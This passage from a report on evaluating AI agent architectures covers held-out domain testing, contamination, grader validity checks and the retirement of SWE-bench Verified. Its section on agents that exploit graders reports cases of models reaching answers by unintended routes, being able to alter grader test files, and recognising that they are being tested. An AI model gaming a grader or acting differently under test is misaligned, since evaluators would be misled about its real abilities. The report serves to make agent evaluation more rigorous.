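It would start to become a different domain if the procedure changed, for example by adding a rule and a tool. The hospital might accept a delivery only if the batch's safety certificate was valid on the day it arrived, and the agent might have to check this in a register with its own query language.

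Renaming is still useful for detecting recall, which is how *MemoReason* used it. A good score on renamed tasks suggests that the agent didn't depend on remembered names, but it doesn't show whether the agent can work with unfamiliar rules.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes environments from tasks. An environment is a set of rules that determine which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within that environment, with constraints, starting conditions and a test of success. By these definitions, the stethoscope invoice is a new task in an existing environment.

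The paper also defines a behavioural distance between two environments. The same probing agents act in both for a fixed number of steps, and the distance is the largest difference that any of them produces in the record of observations, actions and feedback. If applied literally to text, this distance would count every changed word, so a tester would first have to map the new names back to the old ones. The two invoices would then be at distance zero. This is a position paper, and it does not measure the distance in an experiment.

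Researchers differ on how dissimilar two settings must be to count as separate domains, so a claim that an agent "works in four new domains" can mean very different things. *MemCo* (2026) treats the kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom of a simulated house as four domains. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) require a larger difference. They count shopping on Amazon and shopping on eBay as the same domain, but shopping and mathematical problems as different ones.

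### Describing the distance before seeing results

If developers wait until after the test to judge how far each domain is from the development domains, they can dismiss any domain where the agent failed as too remote. They should write a profile of each domain before the test, like the columns of the table above, and note how many features differ from those of the closest development domain. Someone who has not seen any scores should fill in the profiles.

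Part of the difference between development and held-out tasks can also be measured. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted software tasks into categories and calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' shares. If 60% of development tasks are repairs, 30% new features and 10% set-up work, and the held-out shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, and half their sum is 0.4. The distance ranges from 0 for identical mixtures to 1 for mixtures with no category in common.

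When the development tasks came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, the average distance by field of application was 0.13 for DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and 0.18 for Terminal-Bench. With a separate set of development tasks, it rose to 0.70 and 0.64. The measure depends entirely on the list of categories. All these tasks are computer work, so a distance of 0.70 here may be a smaller change than going from contract review to chemistry.

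### Training in one environment and testing in the others

How similar two domains look can be a poor guide to what carries over between them. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the other three. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (an online shop), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (a laboratory).

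The original model almost never succeeded in the shop or the laboratory, so the researchers could not have detected a decline there. For the main comparison, they first gave it examples from the household, the shop and the laboratory. They then trained it for 150 steps in one environment, repeated this with three random seeds, and averaged the success rates of the last four saved versions.

| Trained in | Household | Shop | Box puzzle | Laboratory |
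|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them yet | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Box puzzle | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Success rose by 20 to 61 points in the training environment and fell in all twelve other combinations of training and test environments, by about 4 points on average. Household training lowered the laboratory score the most, from 18.0% to 10.0%, even though the household and the laboratory look like the most similar pair, since both involve handling objects through text commands. Training on an abstract box puzzle lowered the laboratory score to 13.0%.

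Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much text the agent processes at each step and how long a plan it needs. A typical household state had 1,572 characters, compared with 2,851 to 3,114 in the other environments. They tested the first explanation by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the training observations. Results improved in seven of nine comparisons with the household, shop and puzzle versions of the prepared model. The largest gain was in the household, where the shop-trained model rose from 17.0% to 25.8%. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation across four environments, which the researchers call indicative rather than conclusive.

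The training changed the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Revising an architecture doesn't change the weights, so the company can infer little about its own case from the size of these losses. The study does show why a domain profile should include the amount of text and the length of tasks as well as the subject.

### Drawing domains from a broad list

Developers who choose their own test domains can pick ones that suit their design. A taxonomy built from outside sources reduces this freedom. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 90 broad domains and 354 narrower ones to test general agents. The consumer branch has 22 broad and 101 narrow domains drawn from app stores. The business branch has 38 and 186, based on industry classifications and professional tasks, and the employee branch has 30 and 67, based on work common to many industries.

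For each narrow domain, a web-searching agent collected information about real products and workflows, and people refined it. A language model then turned the information into a simulated environment with its own records, constraints and tools. Automatic checks removed environments that did not run reliably, and human annotators checked whether the tasks were unambiguous and solvable. This process produced 1,431 tasks, including a harder subset of 644.

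A model that leads overall can trail in one branch. On the harder subset, Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 overall (58.5% to 56.5%) but lower on employee tasks (48.1% to 58.5%). The employee branch has only about 100 tasks, so the reversal could be due to chance.

A long list of domains can also look more varied than it is. One model wrote all the OmniaBench environments and tasks, and every environment uses the same format for tool requests. The harder subset includes 354 tasks of its main type, one for each narrow domain, and a single task is far too few to measure performance in a domain. The invented company could borrow the taxonomy without the tasks. It would remove every branch its developers had worked on, and an outsider would pick five of the remaining domains at random, including at least two that need tools no development domain uses.

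### Three strengths of split

The weakest useful split holds back new tasks in a known domain, such as invoices the developers have never seen. An apparent gain can disappear even with this split. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used an automatic search to improve an architecture on some Terminal-Bench tasks and tested it on others. The score changed by +1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, zero with GPT-5.4 and −1.4 with GPT-5.4 mini.

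A stronger split uses a new domain with known tools. The agent might answer questions about clinical guidelines with the same document search it used for contracts. The facts and many of the rules are new, but the developers have already had a chance to fix problems with the search.

The strongest split changes the domain, the tools and the rules together. In the invented suite, network operations comes closest to this because the agent must send commands to live devices whose state keeps changing. Success there would support a broader claim than success with unseen invoices.

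Real splits don't always fit these categories. *ATLaS* (2025) trained agents on tool tasks about weather, to-do lists and films, and held out tool tasks about spreadsheets and academic information. The held-out tasks used new tools, but the agents had already trained on the same general kind of tool use.

This ordering follows a principle in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers used. An agent meant to handle any task in one domain should be tested on held-out tasks, and an agent meant to work in any domain should be tested on held-out domains. Of the 17 agent benchmarks the paper examined, two aimed at full generality, and neither held out domains or planned to.

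They also describe STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, with a score of 35.8%. STeP found a user's profile on a copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This was reasonable for developers who wanted to solve a known set of tasks, but it made the score misleading for someone choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites.

Recent results on automatically tuned architectures show losses when the benchmark changes:

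- Xia and colleagues found that Meta-Harness, an automatic search method, gained 2.0 points on its development tasks and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. Their own method gained 3.2 points there, but its plausible range ran from −2.4 to 8.8.
- In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), two methods tuned on Terminal-Bench fell below the starting architecture on a software-repair benchmark while using 11% to 29% more tokens.
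- *RemoteEvolver* (2026), on agents for Earth observation, found mostly positive transfer to near domains, while transfer to far ones fluctuated and sometimes turned negative.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) suggests one remedy, which is to separate an architecture's general parts from those made for one benchmark and carry over only the general parts. In transfers between two benchmarks for secure code, this method scored 14.2 and 23.3 points above the baseline, while Meta-Harness scored 3.6 and 10.0 points below it.

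### Leaving out one domain at a time

In leave-one-domain-out testing, researchers build a system using every domain except one, test it on that one, and repeat until each domain has been held out once. Eight domains give eight held-out results, and every domain also contributes to development.

Earlier machine learning research also held domains back for testing. DomainBed, a 2020 test suite, trains image classifiers on some styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests them on another, such as sketches. WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets, uses changes that arise in practice, such as medical images from a new hospital. In both cases, researchers can train a new model without the chosen domain.

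The designers of an architecture cannot forget a domain in the same way. Suppose the company's engineers noticed during contract review that the agent overlooked annexes, and added "list all attachments" to the planning prompt. Taking contract review out of the development domains afterwards would not remove that line or what the engineers learned from writing it, so a later test on contract review would not test the architecture on a new domain.

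An automatic search can come closer to starting from scratch. Xu's search begins with a 49-line program, so a researcher could rerun it without one of the benchmarks. Even then, the same people would have designed the search, and the model rewriting the program might have seen the missing benchmark in training. For an architecture designed by people, the practical choices are to keep some domains hidden from the designers or to pay a separate team to build versions that each leave out one domain.

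A sealed domain also works only once. If the company sees a poor result in customs rules and changes its planning prompt in response, customs rules becomes a development domain, and the next version needs a new held-out domain.

### What may change between domains

An agent needs some information about each new domain, such as which commands exist in network operations. The difficulty is supplying this information without redesigning the architecture for each test.

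Rodionov's general agent stayed unchanged across environments, although it could write new tools for itself during a run. Each environment included a description of the task, the permitted actions and any files needed. Adding a command that runs a program and waits for the result would therefore have created a new version of the Terminal-Bench environment, and every agent would have had to use it for the comparison to be fair.

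In the invented suite, the task description, reference documents and list of tools may change between domains, but the prompts, control logic and limits on steps and retries must stay the same. The agent also may not carry lessons from one held-out task to the next. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) enforces this by freezing each agent's memory, skills and control code and switching off all updates during held-out tests.

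Developers can get around these rules, even without meaning to. They might add advice to a task description, such as to compare the quantities before approving, which effectively makes the description part of a prompt. They might also build a customs tool that returns the correct tariff code, so the agent doesn't have to work it out. People who do not know how either architecture works should therefore write the descriptions and tools.

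Fixed code can also contain assumptions about the domains it came from. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tuned an architecture on medical diagnosis, criminal charges and chemical reactions. The resulting code chose a prompt according to the number and length of the possible labels. If there were many short labels, it allowed several in one answer, which suits a court case with several charges. It did the same for messages from bank customers, although each message had exactly one correct label. When a customer asked for a new card and mentioned living in the United States, the agent gave one label for the request and another for the country, so its answer was wrong.

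On three new datasets, the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower for the tuned architecture than for the baseline. With only one attempt per task, the tuned architecture was slightly ahead on two of the three, so a single-attempt test could have missed the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the code for such assumptions and writing tests that target them.

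The company could instead make the weaker claim that its architecture adapts easily to new domains. It could then tune the architecture in each one, provided the plain loop received the same practice tasks and effort. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a framework that works after training on data from each new setting and an agent that works in new settings unchanged.

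### When the model already knows the domain

Contamination occurs when test material, or something close to it, was in the model's training data. Even when a domain is new to the architecture and its designers, the model may have been trained on thousands of pages about it. Tariff schedules and chemistry textbooks are public, so a high score in customs rules or chemistry may reflect recall.

*EvoAgentBench* (2026) argues that contamination changes absolute scores but doesn't affect comparisons when every condition uses the same model. This is a good reason to report the lead over a baseline, but contamination can still distort that lead. If the model remembers most of the answers, both architectures will score near 100% and the lead will shrink. The company's check might also work by prompting the model to recall a known answer, and that benefit would disappear on new material.

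Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that earlier exposure can change the result of a held-out test. They compared the model prepared with examples to one that had only a short period of training in the shop. Training on the box puzzle cut the second model's shop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the prepared model's only from 38.3% to 34.0%. On the box puzzle, which the examples did not include, the prepared model lost more. After training in the shop, its puzzle score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%.

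Developers can reduce contamination by using dated, private or newly written tasks. A dated task depends on something that happened after the model's training data ended. The company could use a tariff amendment from last month, supply its text, and choose goods whose code has changed. An agent that returns the old code has probably relied on memory. However, only the new facts are protected, because the model is already familiar with the rules for reading a tariff. That protection ends when a newer model has the amendment in its training data.

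Private tasks come from unpublished records, such as those of a firm's network faults. They stay unfamiliar for longer, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, and running them through another company's model may expose them. Specialists can also write tasks from scratch, which costs more but lets them control which rules the agent must apply, though these tasks may still resemble textbook cases. If somebody posts the answers to any of these tasks online, an agent with web search can find them.

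A quick check is to give the model the questions without tools or documents. If it answers far more of them correctly than it would by guessing, the domain is familiar, and evaluators should note this next to the score.

Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting by the agent's developers a more serious problem than contamination, because developers can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, and a lookup table could in principle score 100%. Keeping the tasks secret helps against both problems.

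### Calculating the generalisation gap

Suppose the company's test produces the following results, which are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The advantage is the planning-and-checking architecture's success rate minus the plain loop's, in percentage points.

| Domain | Use | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Development | +18 |
| Contract review | Development | +15 |
| Software repair | Development | +12 |
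| Clinical guidelines | Held out | +12 |
| Chemistry | Held out | +9 |
| Customs rules | Held out | +1 |
| Archival history | Held out | −4 |
| Network operations | Held out | +7 |

The mean advantage is (18 + 15 + 12)/3 = 15 points in the development domains and (12 + 9 + 1 − 4 + 7)/5 = 5 points in the held-out ones. The generalisation gap is 15 − 5 = 10 points, so two thirds of the lead disappears outside the domains the developers used.

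The held-out mean is exactly five points, which meets the target. It stays positive whichever domain the analyst leaves out, falling to 3.25 without clinical guidelines and rising to 7.25 without archival history, so the result meets the company's requirement that no single domain should account for the lead. But with only five domains, the mean's confidence interval will be wide, so the claim remains undecided.

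The calculation uses advantages because raw scores reflect both the architecture's weaknesses and the domain's difficulty. Suppose the planning-and-checking architecture completes 80% of accounting tasks and 52% of clinical ones, while the plain loop completes 62% and 40%. The architecture's raw score drops by 28 points, but its advantage over the plain loop drops by only 6, from 18 to 12.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove every effect of difficulty, since an architecture can't lead the baseline by much in an easy domain. A small gap can also reflect poor performance overall. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which tested game-playing programs on unseen levels, found small gaps in some games only because the programs did badly on both familiar and unseen levels. The company therefore needs to publish both architectures' scores in every domain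 with the gap.

Xu's results show how misleading a mean can be. The architecture that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for itself beat the starting program by an average of 4.95 points on unseen tasks from the five benchmarks used in development, and by an average of 12.47 points on five other benchmarks. The gap of about −7.5 points makes the architecture appear to work better on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Nearly all of the larger gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires searching a large collection of documents, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting program had aborted on 65 tasks because its searches returned more text than the model could accept. The new architecture shortened the results, and the agent then answered 57 of those tasks correctly. This was a real improvement, but it repaired one fault that was common in one benchmark. Without BrowseComp-Plus, the average gain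 on the other four new benchmarks was 1.58 points, with a plausible range that included zero, and the gap becomes about +3.4.

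## Writing tasks and graders that cannot be passed the wrong way

The company's five-point held-out lead depends on its graders scoring runs correctly. A run can pass undeservedly if the task allowed a shortcut around the intended difficulty or the grader accepted bad work. A run can also fail unfairly if the task was impossible or the grader rejected a correct answer.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) groups these errors into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task. A score measures the ability only if both hold.

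In an invented customs task, an agent must find the six-digit tariff code for a stoneware teapot (691200). Task validity fails if the first search result is a table of teapots and their codes, because the agent can copy the code without applying any rule. It also fails if the ceramics chapter is missing, because the agent then has to guess or rely on memory. Outcome validity fails if the grader looks for "691200" anywhere in the answer, because an agent could pass by listing every code in the chapter. It also fails if the grader rejects "6912.00", the same code with a full stop.

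### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience building tests. The checklist has three parts.

The first part covers task validity. Developers should specify tool versions, stop the evaluation if a web service fails, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment on release. They should also look into odd pilot results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, the hard tasks may have a shortcut.

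The second part covers outcome validity, with checks that depend on the kind of answer. A grader that searches text must handle synonyms, negation and agents that list every possible answer. Code tests must include unusual inputs. If the agent changes records or files, the grader should also check those it was not supposed to change.

The third part covers reporting. Some flaws are too expensive to remove, so developers should disclose them and estimate their effect on the scores.

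Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table lists five of these benchmarks, along with CVE-Bench, which the researchers used as a separate case study.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 38% of the requests are impossible, and leaving the records unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
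| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could alter the grader's test files | An agent could score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests varied the numbers but not their arrangement in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | The grader ignored irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepted blank answers to some tasks | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
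| OSWorld (browser tasks only) | 13 of 46 tasks broke when real websites changed | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looked for traces of an attack instead of its effect | 32.5 points too high |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what a trivial or cheating agent could score, but not that any published score was inflated by that much. The KernelBench figure comes from code that an earlier project had reported as correct, so it is better evidence of actual inflation. The τ-bench result still reflects badly on the benchmark, because the agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

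A flaw like this can also favour one architecture over another. Suppose the final check in the company's planning-and-checking agent keeps sending work back until the agent gives up. That agent would then leave more bookings untouched than the plain loop and get more undeserved passes on the impossible requests. The company would mistakenly credit this lead to better reasoning.

### Writing the tasks and solving them by hand

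*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) reports that more than a year after the checklist appeared, audits were still finding brittle graders and exploitable test environments in widely used benchmarks. The paper sets out current practice in five stages and argues that tasks should have real business value, be written or specified by domain experts, be at the limit of what current agents can do, and produce results that help diagnose failures instead of giving only an average. The business value requirement is the least convincing for testing a claim that is meant to hold in any field. Archival history, for example, has little business value, but it tests whether the architecture can weigh conflicting sources.

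Experts are useful partly because they know what their profession accepts as finished work. For *DeliverBench* (2026), lawyers and investment bankers supplied projects that had lasted weeks or months, along with the source records, feedback and standards for accepting the work. Experts then checked whether an agent could complete each task from the material provided, and whether the instructions matched the rubric, the list of points the grader looks for. If they found a gap in the evidence, the developers had to fix or exclude the task.

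The match between instructions and rubric deserves its own review, because a task's writer easily forgets what the text leaves out. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) has 2,596 scoring criteria for web page building tasks. Two reviewers independently checked that every scored requirement followed unambiguously from the task text. They also checked that no criterion combined two requirements that could fail separately, and that each criterion could produce visible evidence.

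Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, show what happens without this review. They automatically built tasks for Meta from code changes its engineers had already made, and a language model graded each agent's work by comparing it with the original change. Three engineers examined 58 of the model's verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the model had failed an agent's work on a task whose description omitted details the agent could not have known, such as the values in a list. Because the cause was in the task text, a better grader alone might not have removed these errors.

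After the review, someone other than the author should solve each task once by hand, using only the text and tools the agent will get. In an invented example, a customs broker works through the company's 30 customs tasks. Two depend on a ruling that is missing from the folder, and a third has two defensible codes. The company adds the ruling, and for the third task it either accepts both codes or adds a fact that rules one out.

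Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this kind of ambiguity more strictly in *Guardian Agent Bench*, a benchmark of 580 scenarios in six domains. At least two people had to approve each scenario, and the team dropped any scenario with several equally valid sequences of tool calls because these made the grading inconsistent. This rule works for tasks like booking a meeting, but it would remove most tasks in archival history, where two good historians may read the same letters in a different order.

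Solving tasks by hand also reveals broken environments. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test of agents run jointly by government AI institutes and partner bodies from several countries. In the cybersecurity part, two models ran into faults in the virtual machine on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved by other routes, so the faults may not have caused all of these failures, but the scores were probably too low. Solving a task by hand once is not enough if its environment changes. The broken OSWorld tasks, for example, had worked when they were written.

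### Control submissions

A control submission is an answer whose correct verdict the developers already know. Before testing any agent, they run it through the same grader they will use for the agents' answers. Steunebrink includes controls in the quality checks for a new benchmark. The examples in the table are invented.

| Control | Example | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
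| Empty answer | A blank tariff code | Fail | The grader treats the absence of an error as success |
| Do-nothing agent | An agent that reports a router as repaired without sending a command | Fail | The starting state already satisfies the grader, or the grader relies on the agent's report |
| Known wrong answer | The code for a porcelain teapot (691110) | Fail | The grader checks too little |
| Correct but unusual answer | An account that reaches the historian's conclusion from different letters | Pass | The grader requires one wording or one method |
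| The expert's own solution | The broker's code, entered with the agent's tools | Pass | The environment or the reference answer is wrong |

The wrong answer used to test a grader should be almost right. Any grader will reject an answer that isn't a tariff code, but a grader that compares only the first two digits would accept the code for the porcelain teapot, which shares them. *Screen2Bench* (2026), which tests graders with both correct and incorrect attempts at a task, describes a grader that checks only some of a form's required fields and so passes an incomplete form.

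Five controls for each of the company's 240 tasks make 1,200 submissions. A program can generate the empty and do-nothing controls. The unusual correct answers take more work because an expert has to think of them.

Some tasks need special care because the right action is to do nothing. Suppose a network operations task describes a slow connection, and the logs show that the fault lies with another company's equipment. The agent should leave the router alone, but it could do that without reading the logs. The grader therefore has to require the agent to give a reason as well, such as the log entry that locates the fault.

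Shahidi and colleagues ran controls on 142 tasks. Their grader passed the engineers' own change every time. It never passed a change that only added a comment, a change taken from a different task, or meaningless padding of the right length. It passed 8% to 28% of submissions that contained only the first half of the files in the engineers' change. Some of those partial changes may have been good enough by themselves, but the rate is high enough to justify reading them.

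The same grader made the five errors that the engineers found, even though these results look excellent. It went wrong on correct changes that differed from the engineers' version. Controls can only expose the kinds of error that somebody thought to include, and these controls included no such change.

Another useful control is a deliberate shortcut. Ghosh's *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, demonstrates one. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), the agents had to fit curves to eight synthetic spectra of graphene, a form of carbon, and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. A script that only read the peak heights, without fitting any curves, got the expected ratio in all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so Hugging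 Face added checks on the fitted values for each peak.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how far careful review can fall short. The original SWE-bench (2023) consists of problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent has to change the code to fix each problem, and it passes if the project's tests, which it doesn't see, then succeed. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies then used it widely when announcing new models.

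In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same. The reasons are in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

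- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they required one particular implementation and rejected other correct ones.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning that they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned.
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one task with narrow tests, the agent had to make a diagram tool recognise type annotations in code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the description, so many correct solutions failed immediately. In a task with wide tests, the description covered one bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Running the tests on a correct but unusual answer would have exposed the first flaw, and an engineer working only from the description would probably have run into both.

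OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. That is still a large share, given that the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. People could learn little about the models from most of the remaining failures.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. This adds to the problem with narrow tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A rising score could therefore mean that the models' training data included more of the benchmark. OpenAI assembled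 the benchmark itself, so it had little reason to exaggerate the flaws in the tests.

The same tests were also too lenient in places. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix, and report that 24% of the top 50 places in the public ranking were wrong as a result. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differed by less than the tests' own errors. Correcting the errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes would have, which suggests that their order meant little even before the correction.

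The research group Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### Grading by code, by people and by models

Code is usually the cheapest grader, and well-written code returns the same result for the same answer every time. It suits tasks with a definite end state, such as a tariff code, an approved invoice or a changed device setting. But a mistake in the grading code recurs in every run, so running more tasks doesn't average it out. Grading only pass or fail can also discard useful information. When Hu reran part of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests had reduced to pass or fail.

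People can grade work that no program could, such as an argued account of a historical dispute. But they are slow and expensive, and they miss things, as the three engineers who reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task did. Graders should not know which architecture produced the work, because someone who expects the planning-and-checking agent to be thorough may judge its answers to be more thorough than they are.

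A language model used as a grader, or judge, can also read free text, and it is much cheaper than a person. The main difficulty is that its verdicts depend on the model used and the information it is given. In tests by Shahidi and colleagues on two related benchmarks, a judge that graded the same work twice gave mostly consistent verdicts (agreement beyond chance was 0.81, where 1 is perfect). A judge from a different AI developer ranked the agents in the same order but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. So the company has to use one judge for both architectures, and it can't compare its success rates with those from a suite that used a different judge.

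Shahidi and colleagues also broke their grader on purpose, using about 50 tasks. The normal grader passed 64% to 73% of each model's work. When the judge saw only the agent's account of its work, and never the code, it passed 90% to 96%. The broken grader's average scores still put the stronger models above the weaker ones, so the company can't take a plausible ranking as evidence that its grader works. It has to give the judge the actual result, such as the final state of the router or the documents that the historical account cites.

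In the invented suite, code can grade the tasks in accounting, software repair, customs rules and network operations. In the other domains, code can check any part with a definite answer, and a person or a tested judge can grade the rest.

### Checking the grader in each domain

In the joint testing exercise, two models judged whether agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and people graded the same runs. One judge disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. UK AISI concludes that such judges can give a rough indication but cannot reliably replace human evaluators.

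Naik and colleagues report a much better result. Their judge agreed with people on 56 of 60 cases (93%). The two findings are compatible because this judge had a reference sequence of tool calls and the scenarios had only one right path. The joint exercise used a small dataset and unnamed models that may be weaker than current ones. People also make mistakes, so not every disagreement is the judge's error.

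But 60 cases are very few for six domains. If each domain supplied ten cases and all four disagreements came from one of them, the judge would have been right only six times out of ten there, and the overall 93% would have hidden it. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that the accuracy of model graders varies across domains, and they recommend a pilot to measure it. (The same model also wrote the scenarios for this benchmark, a separate source of bias.)

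A little algebra shows what an unchecked grader does to the company's result. Let p be an architecture's true success rate, a the share of failed runs that the grader wrongly passes, and b the share of successful runs that it wrongly fails. The measured success rate is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

If a and b are the same for both architectures, subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the first term, so

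measured lead = true lead × (1 − a − b)

Suppose the architecture's true lead is 10 points in both accounting and archival history. In accounting, a program checks the records and makes no mistakes, so the measured lead is 10. In archival history, a lenient judge passes 20% of bad accounts and fails 5% of good ones, so the measured lead is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. The company would report that the architecture loses a quarter of its advantage in an unfamiliar domain, even though the grader's errors caused the whole difference.

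The error can also create a lead. Suppose both architectures really succeed on half the tasks, but the planning-and-checking agent writes longer and more confident accounts. If the judge passes 30% of that agent's failures but only 20% of the plain loop's, and fails 5% of the good accounts from each, the measured success rates are 62.5% and 57.5%. The planning-and-checking agent then leads by five points, exactly the company's target, even though the two architectures are equally able.

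An expert in each domain should grade a sample of runs from both architectures, including some the judge passed and some it failed. The expert should grade them before seeing the judge's verdicts. In the review at Meta, the engineers saw the judge's reasoning first, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. If the historian disagrees with the judge on 8 of 30 accounts and the chemist on 1 of 30 answers, the company can keep the judge for chemistry and have the historian grade everything in archival history. With 30 tasks and two architectures, that is 60 accounts, which one person can read.

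### Agents that exploit a grader or recognise a test

Capable agents can find flaws that the controls missed, because they search widely for ways to satisfy the request, including ones the task writer didn't intend. Some alter the grader or satisfy it without doing the task, and others come across the answers.

The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction to the model's scores on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, a month after publishing the scores, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found more cases in which the model had reached an answer by an unintended route. For a team of agents working together, it found 11 such cases. It blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single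 agent, it marked three further answers wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

The corrections are tiny, which suggests that the leaks hardly affected the score. The cases that neither method detected are a bigger worry, since nobody knows how many there were. The two ways of correcting also differ, because a rerun gives the agent a second chance at the question, while marking the answer wrong assumes that the agent could not have found it without the leak. The company should choose one rule before the test and apply it to both architectures, because an agent that checks its work may also search longer and come across leaked answers more often.

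The changelog links the BrowseComp correction to a post on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. While working on a task in the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning an option from a later release that the task description did not clearly require. It then noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, so it was predicting the grader as well as solving the problem.

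An agent that recognises a test may look for published answers or take more care than it would in ordinary use. Either way, its score is a weaker guide to how it will handle a real customs declaration. Participants in the joint exercise recommend realistic tasks and tools, partly because they may make a model less likely to notice the simulation. An invoice from "Test Supplier 3" in a folder called "eval" makes the test obvious. Realism is only a partial remedy, though, since a model may suspect a test without writing anything about it.

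The company should keep the grader and the reference answers on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and reset the environment after every run. If the agent has web access, the company should also block pages that contain the tasks or their answers.

Someone also needs to read the records of the agents' runs, starting with unexpected passes, such as a success on a task that every other agent failed, and then the failures. PyTorchKR reports that in the graphene tasks, 11 of the 13 failures by one model, gpt-oss-120b, had left no results file, and the other two had a wrong fit. The score counted all 13 the same way, and only the records showed that the model had rarely got the science wrong.

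## Testing with repetition, rewording, distraction and faults

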